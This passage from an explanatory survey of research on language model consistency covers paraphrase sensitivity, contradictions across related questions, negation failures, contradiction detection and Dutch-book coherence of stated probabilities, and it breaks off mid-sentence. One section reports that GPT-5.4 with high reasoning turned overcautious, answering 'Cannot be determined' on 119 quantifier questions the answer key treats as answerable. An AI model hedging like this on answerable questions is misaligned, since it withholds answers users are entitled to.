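| Mismatch rate | Questions where the original answer differs from the majority (B, C) | 2/5 = 40% |
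| Flip rate, right to wrong | Share of originally right questions that the majority gets wrong (B) | 1/3 = 33% |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | Share of originally wrong questions that the majority gets right (C) | 1/2 = 50% |
| Conflicting sets | Questions whose paraphrases disagree (B, C, D) | 3/5 = 60% |
| Right on any | Questions with at least one right paraphrase | 4/5 = 80% |
| Right on all | Questions with only right paraphrases | 1/5 = 20% |

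Original and majority-vote accuracy are both 60%, because the loss of B and the gain of C cancel out.

### Steady averages, changing answers

Across the 13 models, average and majority-vote accuracy usually stayed within 5 points of original accuracy, and the largest gap was 7.3 points. Yet the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. GPT-4.1, one of the stronger models in the study, had these results, in percent:

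| Measure | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 38.3 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Average accuracy | 37.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 38.4 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 90.9 |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Right on any | 49.2 | 85.7 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Right on all | 25.0 | 58.5 | 70.0 or 87.2 | 84.6 or 88.1 |

On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 got 309 of 405 scored questions right in their original wording. The majority answer across the rewordings was not right on 18 of those, but was right on 13 that the model had originally missed. Accuracy fell by only five questions, or 1.2 points, although 31 questions gained or lost a right answer. Another six moved between wrong and not attempted, bringing the mismatch to 37 questions, or 9.1%.

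Memorising the wording of a public benchmark would explain why a model fails on a paraphrase, but not gains like those 13, where a model succeeds on a paraphrase after failing on the original.

The highest reported mismatch rates come from very small models. Qwen3 0.6B had the 23% rate, on 129 MATH-500 problems, where it lost 18 right answers and gained 12. The slightly larger Qwen3 1.7B came close to that rate on TruthfulQA, but about half of its mismatches were changes between a wrong answer and no attempt, so only 11% of its questions gained or lost a right answer. Larger models were generally more consistent. Letting a model reason at length before answering also reduced mismatches on most benchmarks, though not for every model. With reasoning, Qwen3 32B's mismatch rate fell from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA but rose from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA.

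The 47% figure, from Qwen3 0.6B on GSM8K, is less certain than the mismatch rates. If a model gets a question right in some wordings but not in others, that set of answers is conflicting, so the share of conflicting sets must be at least "right on any" minus "right on all". For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA that difference is 27.2 points, but the study's main table lists only 21.0% of sets as conflicting. The study's appendix also gives two different values of "right on all" for each mathematics benchmark, so the table above shows both.

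### Faulty paraphrases

A paraphrase that slightly changes a problem can make a model look inconsistent even when it answers both versions correctly. On GSM8K, the human checkers disagreed with the automatic verdict on 7.6% of pairs. If all of those paraphrases were faulty and were spread randomly across questions, a question with 8.4 paraphrases would have a 1 − 0.924^8.4 chance, or nearly half, of having at least one faulty paraphrase. That could lower the "right on all" score a lot while barely affecting the majority vote.

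The GSM8K results fit this explanation. All 13 models, strong and weak, lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points of average accuracy, while GPT-4.1's majority vote lost only 0.4 points.

The researchers also tried a stricter filter, which kept a paraphrase only if GPT-5 agreed it was equivalent. Human agreement on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the best models, but stayed close to 12.7% for GPT-3.5, a weak one. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain about half of GPT-4.1 Mini's mismatches, but they explain almost none of GPT-3.5's.

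### Was it the wording or the run?

The study ran each original question only once. Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so some answers might have changed without any rewording. Rerunning the original questions would measure how often this happens. If 4% of answers changed on a rerun and 9% changed after rewording, the rewording would account for only about 5 percentage points.

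Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran this control in *JudgeSense* on 25 language models acting as judges, which grade text written by other models or people. Each judge graded the same item twice under one instruction and again under a reworded version. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" might be reworded as "Is the following statement accurate?" The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement between wordings minus its agreement with itself when the instruction is repeated.

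Four of the judges show why the control matters. Their task was to rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, reworded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 66.8% | −33.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% | −18.0 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | −6.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | −5.4 points |

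Llama 3 repeated its ratings exactly until the wording changed, while DeepSeek V4 Flash changed a third of its ratings even when the wording stayed the same. Without the control, the two models would look about equally sensitive to wording. The subtraction is less useful for a judge that seldom repeats its ratings, because rewording can't lower its agreement much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret any difference where same-wording agreement is below 90%.

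Averaged over the judges above that limit, rewording lowered agreement by 18 points on coherence, 6 on factual accuracy, and 3 to 5 on choosing the more relevant passage or the better response. Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, and once the researchers allowed for this, only the effects on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points. Wording therefore has an effect beyond run-to-run variation, and its size depends on the task. However, no independent judge checked that the 40 pairs of instructions were equivalent.

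Studies of bias can use rewording as a control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the gender swap result is not by itself evidence of gender bias. When Yang and colleagues applied the same comparison to an earlier study of patient demographics and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method still detected a clear gender bias in a different task, guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

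### More wordings, wider gaps

As researchers add wordings, the "right on all" score falls and the "right on any" score rises, even if the model stays the same. Similarly, pass^k falls and pass@k rises with more runs. A model with a 10% chance of success on each wording, independently of the others, has a 57% chance of succeeding on at least one of eight wordings.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) observed this kind of growth in practice, as the number of distinct answers kept rising when the researchers went from one paraphrase to five. The gap between "any" and "all" can therefore be compared only between studies that use the same number of wordings. The chance that two randomly chosen wordings get different verdicts depends much less on this number. If the model answers six of eight wordings correctly, this chance is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375.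 For GPT-4.1, the average was 0.10 on TruthfulQA and 0.08 on GSM8K.

The Maryland researchers interpret "right on any" as latent knowledge, because a model is unlikely to guess a free-form answer correctly. This reasoning is persuasive when the answer is a person's name or an exact date, but weaker when a question has only a few plausible answers, because a model is then more likely to guess correctly at least once in eight attempts.

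*Beyond Compression* (2026) reduced the role of luck by using exactly three paraphrases of each problem, running each paraphrase 16 times, and counting it as solved if any run succeeded. Before the later stages of its training, Qwen3-8B solved at least one paraphrase for 55% of the mathematics problems and all three for 33%. The fully trained version reached 90% and 87%, so the gap narrowed from 22 percentage points to 3. DSMath-7B, a mathematics model, still had a gap of 25 points after training, at 45% and 20%.

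### Results on newer models

The newest OpenAI models in the Maryland study's main comparison of 13 models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025. The appendix adds OpenAI's later open model GPT-OSS 20B on the two mathematics benchmarks, where its mismatch rates, 3.6% on GSM8K and 4.4% on MATH-500, were close to GPT-4.1's. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. In the worst of three styles of paraphrase, average accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Claude and 5.7 for GPT-5, which was set to minimal reasoning. Adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered accuracy by 1.9 points for Claude and 0.8 for GPT-5, compared with 21.6 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest commercial models therefore seem far less sensitive to formatting than small open ones.

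These are changes in averages, so they may hide gains and losses that cancel out. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so, as they acknowledge, they can't separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

*Magenta* (2026) reworded the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. K2-Horizon-375B's score fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, one problem fewer, and its 7B version's score fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, three fewer. When combined with a system that checks proofs by computer, each model solved every problem in both wordings, though 30 problems are too few to show that it always would.

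*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) examined four models that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on average accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers, so the wording of a question could change a patient's diagnosis.

Rewording doesn't always matter, though. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied choices such as whether to lead a dog that is in no danger out of shallow water before rescuing an e-book reader. Three Qwen models chose the person or animal 10 to 15 percentage points less often when the researchers removed statements such as "living beings come before property" from the models' written reasoning. Paraphrasing the statements did not have this effect.

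### Asking the model to reword the question itself

If a model can answer some wordings of a question but not others, it might do better by considering several wordings before it answers. The Maryland researchers call this self-paraphrasing. In a single prompt, they instruct the model to write several paraphrases, use them to work out what the user means, and then give one answer or say that it doesn't know.

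On a subset of SimpleQA, the share of right answers rose for six of seven models, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. Wrong answers often rose much more:

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Not attempted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
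| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

GPT-3.5 gave about nine extra wrong answers for every extra right one. Much of its gain probably came from attempting more questions, and a user who would rather hear "I don't know" than a false answer would be worse off. GPT-4.1 had the best result: right answers rose 2.4 points, with almost no increase in wrong ones. The experiment did not include a prompt that gave the model more room to think without paraphrasing, so it can't show that the paraphrases caused the improvement.

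Another option is to ask the question separately in each wording and take the most common answer. With GPT-4.1, this raised accuracy on SimpleQA only from 38.3% to 38.4% and lowered it slightly on the other three benchmarks. Some wordings may produce the right answer, but voting selects it only if it is the most common one.

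## Contradictions between answers to related questions

A traveller might ask a model when the last train home leaves and get the answer 23:05. If the traveller then asks whether any train home leaves after 23:30 and the model answers yes, it has contradicted itself, even though the second question is not a rewording of the first.

A contradiction is a set of answers that cannot all be true. At least one of them must be wrong, and an evaluator can tell this without checking the facts. Finding other errors requires comparing the answers with the facts. Suppose a model says that the last train leaves at 23:40 and that there is a train after 23:30, when no train actually leaves after 23:30. Both answers are wrong, but they don't contradict each other.

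A model can also give incompatible answers to the same question, such as 23:05 when asked on Monday and 23:40 when asked on Tuesday. Researchers measure that separately, because it shows only that the model has more than one likely answer to a single question. Answers to different questions can contradict each other even if the model repeats each answer exactly.

Two claims conflict only if they are about the same thing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which defines contradictions within a single response, requires both claims to concern the same object, time, conditions and way of measuring. It also requires that the response not retract either claim, so "the total is 40; no, 42" is a correction rather than a contradiction.

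### Relations between questions

Tests for contradiction rely on a few simple logical relations.

| Relation | Example questions | Contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: a claim and its denial cannot both be true | Is a whale a fish? Is it false that a whale is a fish? | No, no |
| Contrapositive: "if P, then Q" means the same as "if not Q, then not P" | Does every square have four sides? If a shape does not have four sides, can we be sure it is not a square? | Yes, no |
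| Transitivity: some relations carry over from one pair to the next | Is Anna older than Ben? Is Ben older than Cleo? Is Anna older than Cleo? | Yes, yes, no |
| Mutual exclusion: at most one of the claims can be true | Is Paris in France? Is Paris in Germany? | Yes, yes |

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, turned relations like these into formulas and applied them to the next-word probabilities of 12 pre-trained models. On negation, each model beat chance on at most 23.1% of the examples. On implication, larger models often did worse. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of examples on which a model beat chance fell from 79.7% for the smallest model to 45.2% for the largest.

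The larger models gave more probability to a specific ending, as in "A Golden Retriever is a dog", than to a broader one such as "mammal". But "dog" is also the more common ending, so a low probability for "mammal" doesn't mean that the model would deny that a retriever is a mammal. Asking a model questions and comparing its answers is a more direct test.

### Five questions with one underlying answer

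*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, July 2026) tests whether models contradict themselves across related questions. Its benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 families of questions, 50 for each of seven kinds of reasoning. Each family has a base question and four reformulations.

In one family, the base question gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version restates the rule as "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining." The double negation asks, "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" The right answer to all three is yes. A negation flip asks whether the ground is not wet, so the right answer becomes no. The last version, in the passive voice, is a control because it changes the grammar but not the logic.

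Gu and Chen generated the questions from templates. They checked all 350 base questions by hand before adding the reformulations, then audited the resulting families of five questions and corrected faulty wording and labels. They did not measure how often independent reviewers would agree on the labels. A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five correctly.

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive |
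|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
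| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini got 346 base questions right, but it got every question right in only 211 families. The older o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before it answers, got 345 base questions and 339 whole families right. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the failures may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

### What extra reasoning repaired and broke

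GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Raising it from none to high lifted GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency from 60.3% to 85.4%, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 22 more families in nested negation, seven more in propositional logic and seven more in conditional fallacies, but on 36 fewer in quantifiers, the questions that depend on words such as "all" and "some".

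Questions with nested negation can be solved step by step. For example, one question applies three negations to the claim that cats are mammals. Two of them cancel, leaving one, so the answer is no. GPT-5.4's consistency on these question families rose from 50% to 94% with high reasoning effort.

The extra reasoning made GPT-5.4 overcautious on the 250 quantifier questions. The model answered "Cannot be determined" five times without the extra reasoning and 119 times with it, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 52.4%, and the number of consistent families fell from 46 to 10.

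Gu and Chen do not establish why this happened. The model may have applied a convention of modern logic, under which "all unicorns have horns" doesn't imply that any unicorns exist. It might then not infer "some" from "all", and the answer key would be partly at fault. But the model did not apply any such rule consistently. Only five of the 119 "Cannot be determined" answers were to one of the five question types, so at most five families can have received that answer to every question. At least 35 of the 40 inconsistent families combine "Cannot be determined" with a definite answer.

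### How much of the gap is contradiction

Requiring five right answers makes a family much harder to pass than a single question. If GPT-5.4-mini's failures on the four main reformulations were independent, the chance of passing all four would be

0.724 × 0.846 × 0.946 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57.

This estimate is approximate because some families use other reformulations, but it is close to the actual 60.3%. Averaged over all 1,400 reformulations, GPT-5.4-mini's rate is about 88%. With only one related question per family, the gap below base accuracy would therefore have been about 10 points, so most of the 38.6-point gap comes from asking four related questions. Larger families would widen the gap further, just as pass^k falls when k rises.

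The right answer to the base question determines the right answer to each reformulation, so a family with a right base answer and a wrong reformulation always contains a contradiction. GPT-5.4-mini answered the base question correctly in 346 families and got every reformulation right in 211 of those, which leaves 135 with a contradiction. It got the base question wrong in four other families, which may or may not contain contradictions. If the answer key is right, between 38.6% and 39.7% of all the families contain a contradiction.

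Distinguishing error from contradiction matters more when base errors are common. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort failed 47 families, and its base answer was wrong in 25 of them. If all five answers in a family are wrong in the same way, the model is mistaken but has not contradicted itself. The headline scores are therefore consistent with anywhere from 22 to 47 contradictory families. Only the breakdown of the quantifier answers shows that the number is near the top of that range.

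A pure contradiction count would ignore the answer key. It would convert each answer into an answer to the base question, so that a no to "Is the ground not wet?" becomes a yes to "Is the ground wet?", and check whether the converted answers agree. CRTBench's rates for single reformulations may already work this way. Gu and Chen say these rates require correct answers to both the base question and the reformulation. Under that definition, a model's rate couldn't exceed its accuracy on base questions, but Claude Sonnet 4 has 96.9% on negation flips and 95.1% on base questions over the same 350 families. Agreement with the model's own base answer fits the published figures better.

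Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, also measure how large a contradiction is, using the smallest share of answers that would have to change to make them all consistent. If a model answers that Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cleo and Cleo is older than Anna, changing any one of the three answers removes the contradiction, so the score is 1/3. If the true order is fixed in advance, the same formula gives the ordinary error rate.

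Lin and colleagues asked models to compare the dates of every pair of items in three sets of 20. To remove the contradictions, DeepSeek-R1 would have had to change 1.1% to 9.5% of its answers, and o4-mini 3.7% to 14.7%. These figures are upper limits on the minimum share of answers that would have to change, which the researchers approximated because it is hard to compute exactly. In a separate family-tree test, DeepSeek-R1 described the same person as both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

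### Asking what is not the capital of Spain

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) paired each question from six benchmarks, covering facts, logic puzzles and images, with a negated version. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid would be a good answer. Other negated versions used "n't", "never" or "by no means". The researchers discarded 17% of the pairs as faulty, leaving 105,048.

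The researchers asked the original and negated questions separately and counted only cases where the model had answered the original correctly. The eight models repeated that answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, which is like naming Madrid both as Spain's capital and as a city that is not its capital. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. When models did change their answer, they nearly always gave the right kind of answer, such as another city.

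Models were more likely to give the same answer to a question and its negation when they were more confident in the original answer. They also tended to give one particular reply to negated questions of a given type. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will usually be right about Spain but wrong about France.

Yoon and colleagues examined the internal activity of four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to find the cause. Research suggests that people recall the original answer and use it to work out what to exclude. In the model, the word "not" weakens recall of "Madrid", increases support for city names in general, and boosts a favourite such as "Paris". The model doesn't reliably adjust that boost to the answer it has to avoid, so it still answers "Madrid" if recall of "Madrid" isn't weakened enough.

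Several results support this account. In one part of Gemma 3 12B that helps recall the original answer, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Artificially strengthening the suppression and the boost to alternatives changed about 42% of the failed answers. Training the model to suppress confident answers more strongly raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6% on the benchmark used for training, and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five.

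Weak suppression therefore explains many but not all of the failures. The evidence is strongest for the Gemma models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, removing the negation signal at the layer chosen for the main comparison had no clear effect on the relative scores of the two answers. The researchers could not examine the internals of GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.

### Are the questions too unnatural?

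People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a helpful reader might take "not" for a typo, perhaps for "now", and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues used a language model to screen their questions, but told it to judge "grammaticality, not naturalness". They also dropped an instruction-based version labelled "incorrect option", which might have shown whether models do better when the request is clearer.

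The wording of a negation can affect how accurately models answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". The models were right 52.3% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 33.6% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid".

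Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 23.5% of the first kind of question and 84.5% of the second, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%. Many people would also have answered yes to the second kind, because "Is it not correct that…?" often invites agreement in ordinary English, much like "isn't it?"

CRTBench's double negations have the same weakness. "Is it NOT the case that…?" can also be read as inviting agreement, although the capital letters make the literal reading more likely. This ambiguity does not explain GPT-5.4-mini's worst results, which were on contrapositives.

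The Madrid questions are less open to this objection. Nobody who wanted the answer "Madrid" would ask what is not the capital, so a model that gives that answer has either ignored the "not" or treated it as a mistake. Everyday questions can also depend on a "not", as when a patient asks which medicine on a list is not safe with alcohol. The study did not test questions like that, so its figures of 37% to 71% do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

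Hasan and colleagues also found a simpler source of contradiction, a fixed preference for answering yes or no. A model that always answers yes contradicts itself whenever it is asked both a question and its negation. Only nine of the 29 models were right more than half the time both when the correct answer was yes and when it was no. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the nine, but GPT-5.4-mini was not. Most models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made the bias worse.

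### Finding contradictions in free text

In a long answer or a set of documents, an evaluator has to find the related claims before comparing them. This usually takes four steps:

1. **Split the text into claims.** "The firm opened in 1998 and has an office in Lyon" becomes two claims, each of which should make sense by itself.
2. **Pair the claims.** A text with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten claims and 1,225 for fifty.
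3. **Screen the pairs.** Software keeps those that deal with similar subjects.
4. **Judge each remaining pair.** An entailment classifier, a small model trained for this task, decides whether the first claim implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A larger language model can do the same job from written instructions.

Using a language model to split text into claims works well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims. One claim misstated the original text, and another 13 needed surrounding text to make sense.

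Combining the verdicts is less reliable, because each extra claim adds a chance of a false alarm. *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) used a simple rule to combine the verdicts on single facts into one for the whole sentence. When the rule labelled a sentence contradictory, it was correct 94% of the time for sentences with one fact and 71% of the time for those with three.

Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, applied the method to the personnel policies of a local government. Its 1,755 clauses form about 1.5 million pairs. Software first reduced these to about 31,000 by matching each clause with the most promising candidates, and a small language model cut them to 490. The researchers had planted 100 contradictions, and different judges produced these results:

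| Judge | Contradictions found, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 62 | 41 |
| GPT-5.1, seeing only the two clauses | 81 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1, also seeing five clauses on either side | 76 | 5 |

Context removed most of GPT-5.1's false alarms because a general rule can seem to conflict with another clause until the next sentence states an exception. Two rules can also seem to conflict when they apply to different people, such as lecturers and temporary staff. The method found five real contradictions in the policies of a university and a US federal agency. For example, two of the university's policies required different forms for the same discrimination report.

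Naturally occurring contradictions can be harder to detect than planted ones. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, an older model, to judge 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. It detected 67.4% of them overall, including 75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that required reasoning.

In a separate test on pairs of sentences, GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported a contradiction in 11.3% of pairs where the evidence supported the claim and in 30.7% of pairs where the evidence was insufficient. It gave every contradiction verdict in the sentence tests a confidence of at least 85%, so discarding verdicts with lower confidence would not have removed any false alarms.

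Newer judges still make many mistakes. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested six models on 1,646 documents and reasoning chains, some of them self-contradictory. The best, gpt-6-sol, reached a balanced accuracy of 77.1%, the average of its accuracy on contradictory texts and on the others. Guessing would score 50%. A cheaper model called jev, which returns only a verdict and a probability, missed 49% of the contradictory documents and 81% of the contradictory reasoning chains.

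Most pairs of claims in a text do not conflict, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real contradictions. Suppose a 50-claim answer contains two contradictory pairs among its 1,225, and a judge catches three-quarters of contradictions but wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. On average, it will report 1.5 real contradictions and about 12 false ones. Sami and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they asked two models to find every self-contradiction in whole documents. The models found more than 90% of the planted ones but raised seven or eight false alarms for each. The raw count is a poor estimate of how often a model contradicts itself until people have checked a sample of the flagged pairs.

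## Probabilities that do not fit together

Models can also give inconsistent probabilities. A model may say in one conversation that there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and in another that there is a 50% chance of no rain. These answers conflict less directly than a yes and a no, but they are still inconsistent. Stated probabilities are coherent if they could all come from one probability distribution, and these two could not because they add up to 110%.

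### Bets that win whatever happens

The classic test of coherence treats probabilities as prices. If the probability of rain is 60%, then 60 cents is a fair price to buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to rain and 50% to no rain. Someone trading at the model's prices could sell a bet on rain for 60 cents and a bet on no rain for 50 cents, collecting $1.10. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the seller pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents. If the two probabilities added up to less than 100%, buying both bets would be profitable instead.

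A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists, a theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937).

If the prices all come from one distribution, every bet has an average profit of zero under that distribution. So does any combination of bets, which therefore can't make a profit in every outcome. The harder half of the theorem is that every incoherent set of probabilities allows some combination that profits in every outcome. So if a set of answers passes the test, no other test based on the rules of probability can fault those same answers, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*.

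### The size of the best Dutch book

A plain pass or fail would treat a rounding error like a gross contradiction. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore measure the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the stated probabilities of n events, and let oᵢ be 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses stakes b₁, …, bₙ, which are negative for bets sold, and makes

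profit = b₁(o₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(oₙ − pₙ).

The measure is the largest worst-case profit a computer can find when the sizes of all stakes add up to no more than 1. In the rain example, the stakes total $2 and the profit is 10 cents, so the measure is 0.10 / 2 = 0.05.

The same number is also the smallest limit on the change to each probability that still allows the set to be made coherent. Moving rain from 60% to 55% and no rain from 50% to 45% repairs the example, and no repair could keep both changes below 5 percentage points. The guaranteed profit equals this limit because a bettor profits only from the distance between the stated prices and coherent ones. If every price is within 0.05 of a coherent set, stakes totalling 1 can't guarantee more than 0.05, and the bettor can always guarantee that much if no coherent set is closer.

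In one of the study's more incoherent cases, the model estimated probabilities for a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. It gave 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833.

A bettor can buy a bet on each narrow range and sell one on the wide range, each with a stake of one third. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third on one of the purchased bets and pays a third on the sold bet. If it falls elsewhere, no bet pays out. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.0111. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount would make the narrow probabilities add up to the wide one.

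### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a single date in late 2025. The researchers gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. Dividing the possible returns at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations gives four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session, as if from a different user, so the model had no access to its other answers.

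The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's answers coherent would therefore require changing at least one probability in a typical set by about 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B's average was still about 40 times what rounding to four decimal places could produce.

Accuracy varied far less. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. The range is narrow partly because next-day returns are so hard to predict that a forecaster can do little better than quote long-run frequencies. If returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, quoting its frequencies would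 score about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range.

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Some of this link is mathematical. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set improves their average Brier score whatever the outcome. In the rain example, the correction lowers the average score from 0.205 to 0.2025 if it rains and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if it doesn't.

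The gain is small because it depends on the square of the change. Among the most coherent models the gain would be negligible, so most of their agreement in rank probably has another cause, such as general ability. Some of the models may also have learned from data published after the test dates, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

### Asking about the same events in other ways

Most of the study's further experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, which had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. The experiments used the same 14 next-day events but changed how the model was asked about them.

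| Change | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Add a count of past returns in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to make that count itself, then adjust it | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Nearly zero |
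| Average up to five runs before scoring | Slightly lower |
| Add a personal remark or an irrelevant number | Usually higher, up to about tenfold |

Averaging helped little because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs. The incoherence therefore came mostly from stable answers that did not fit together, not from variation between runs.

The irrelevant remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a mention of a phone battery at 70%. In one of the two most harmful remarks, the person asking said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. This was plausibly harmful because the same remark accompanied every question. If it pulled each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, an event at 30% would rise to 34% while its opposite stayed at 70%, and the two would add up to 104%.

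Incoherence also grew when questions linked two stocks or several days. Adding questions cannot lower the measure, since a bettor can ignore the extra ones, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set of eight events combined the four ranges for stock A with four joint events, such as "A falls in the lowest range and B in the highest".

In the linked sets, the four joint events covered every way for A to land in one range, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the other sets, the joint events were spread across A's ranges, so this constraint did not apply. The guaranteed profit was 0.001 higher in the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison using two days. These differences are small, but GPT-OSS-120B's baseline was only 0.002.

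### Testing answers that nobody can check

Researchers can find a Dutch book without knowing the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar asked about returns two, five and ten years ahead and could score the answers immediately. The scores ranged from 0.007 to 0.008.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, had proposed this kind of test for models that outperform people, and for other cases where nobody knows the right answer. Their argument has three premises:

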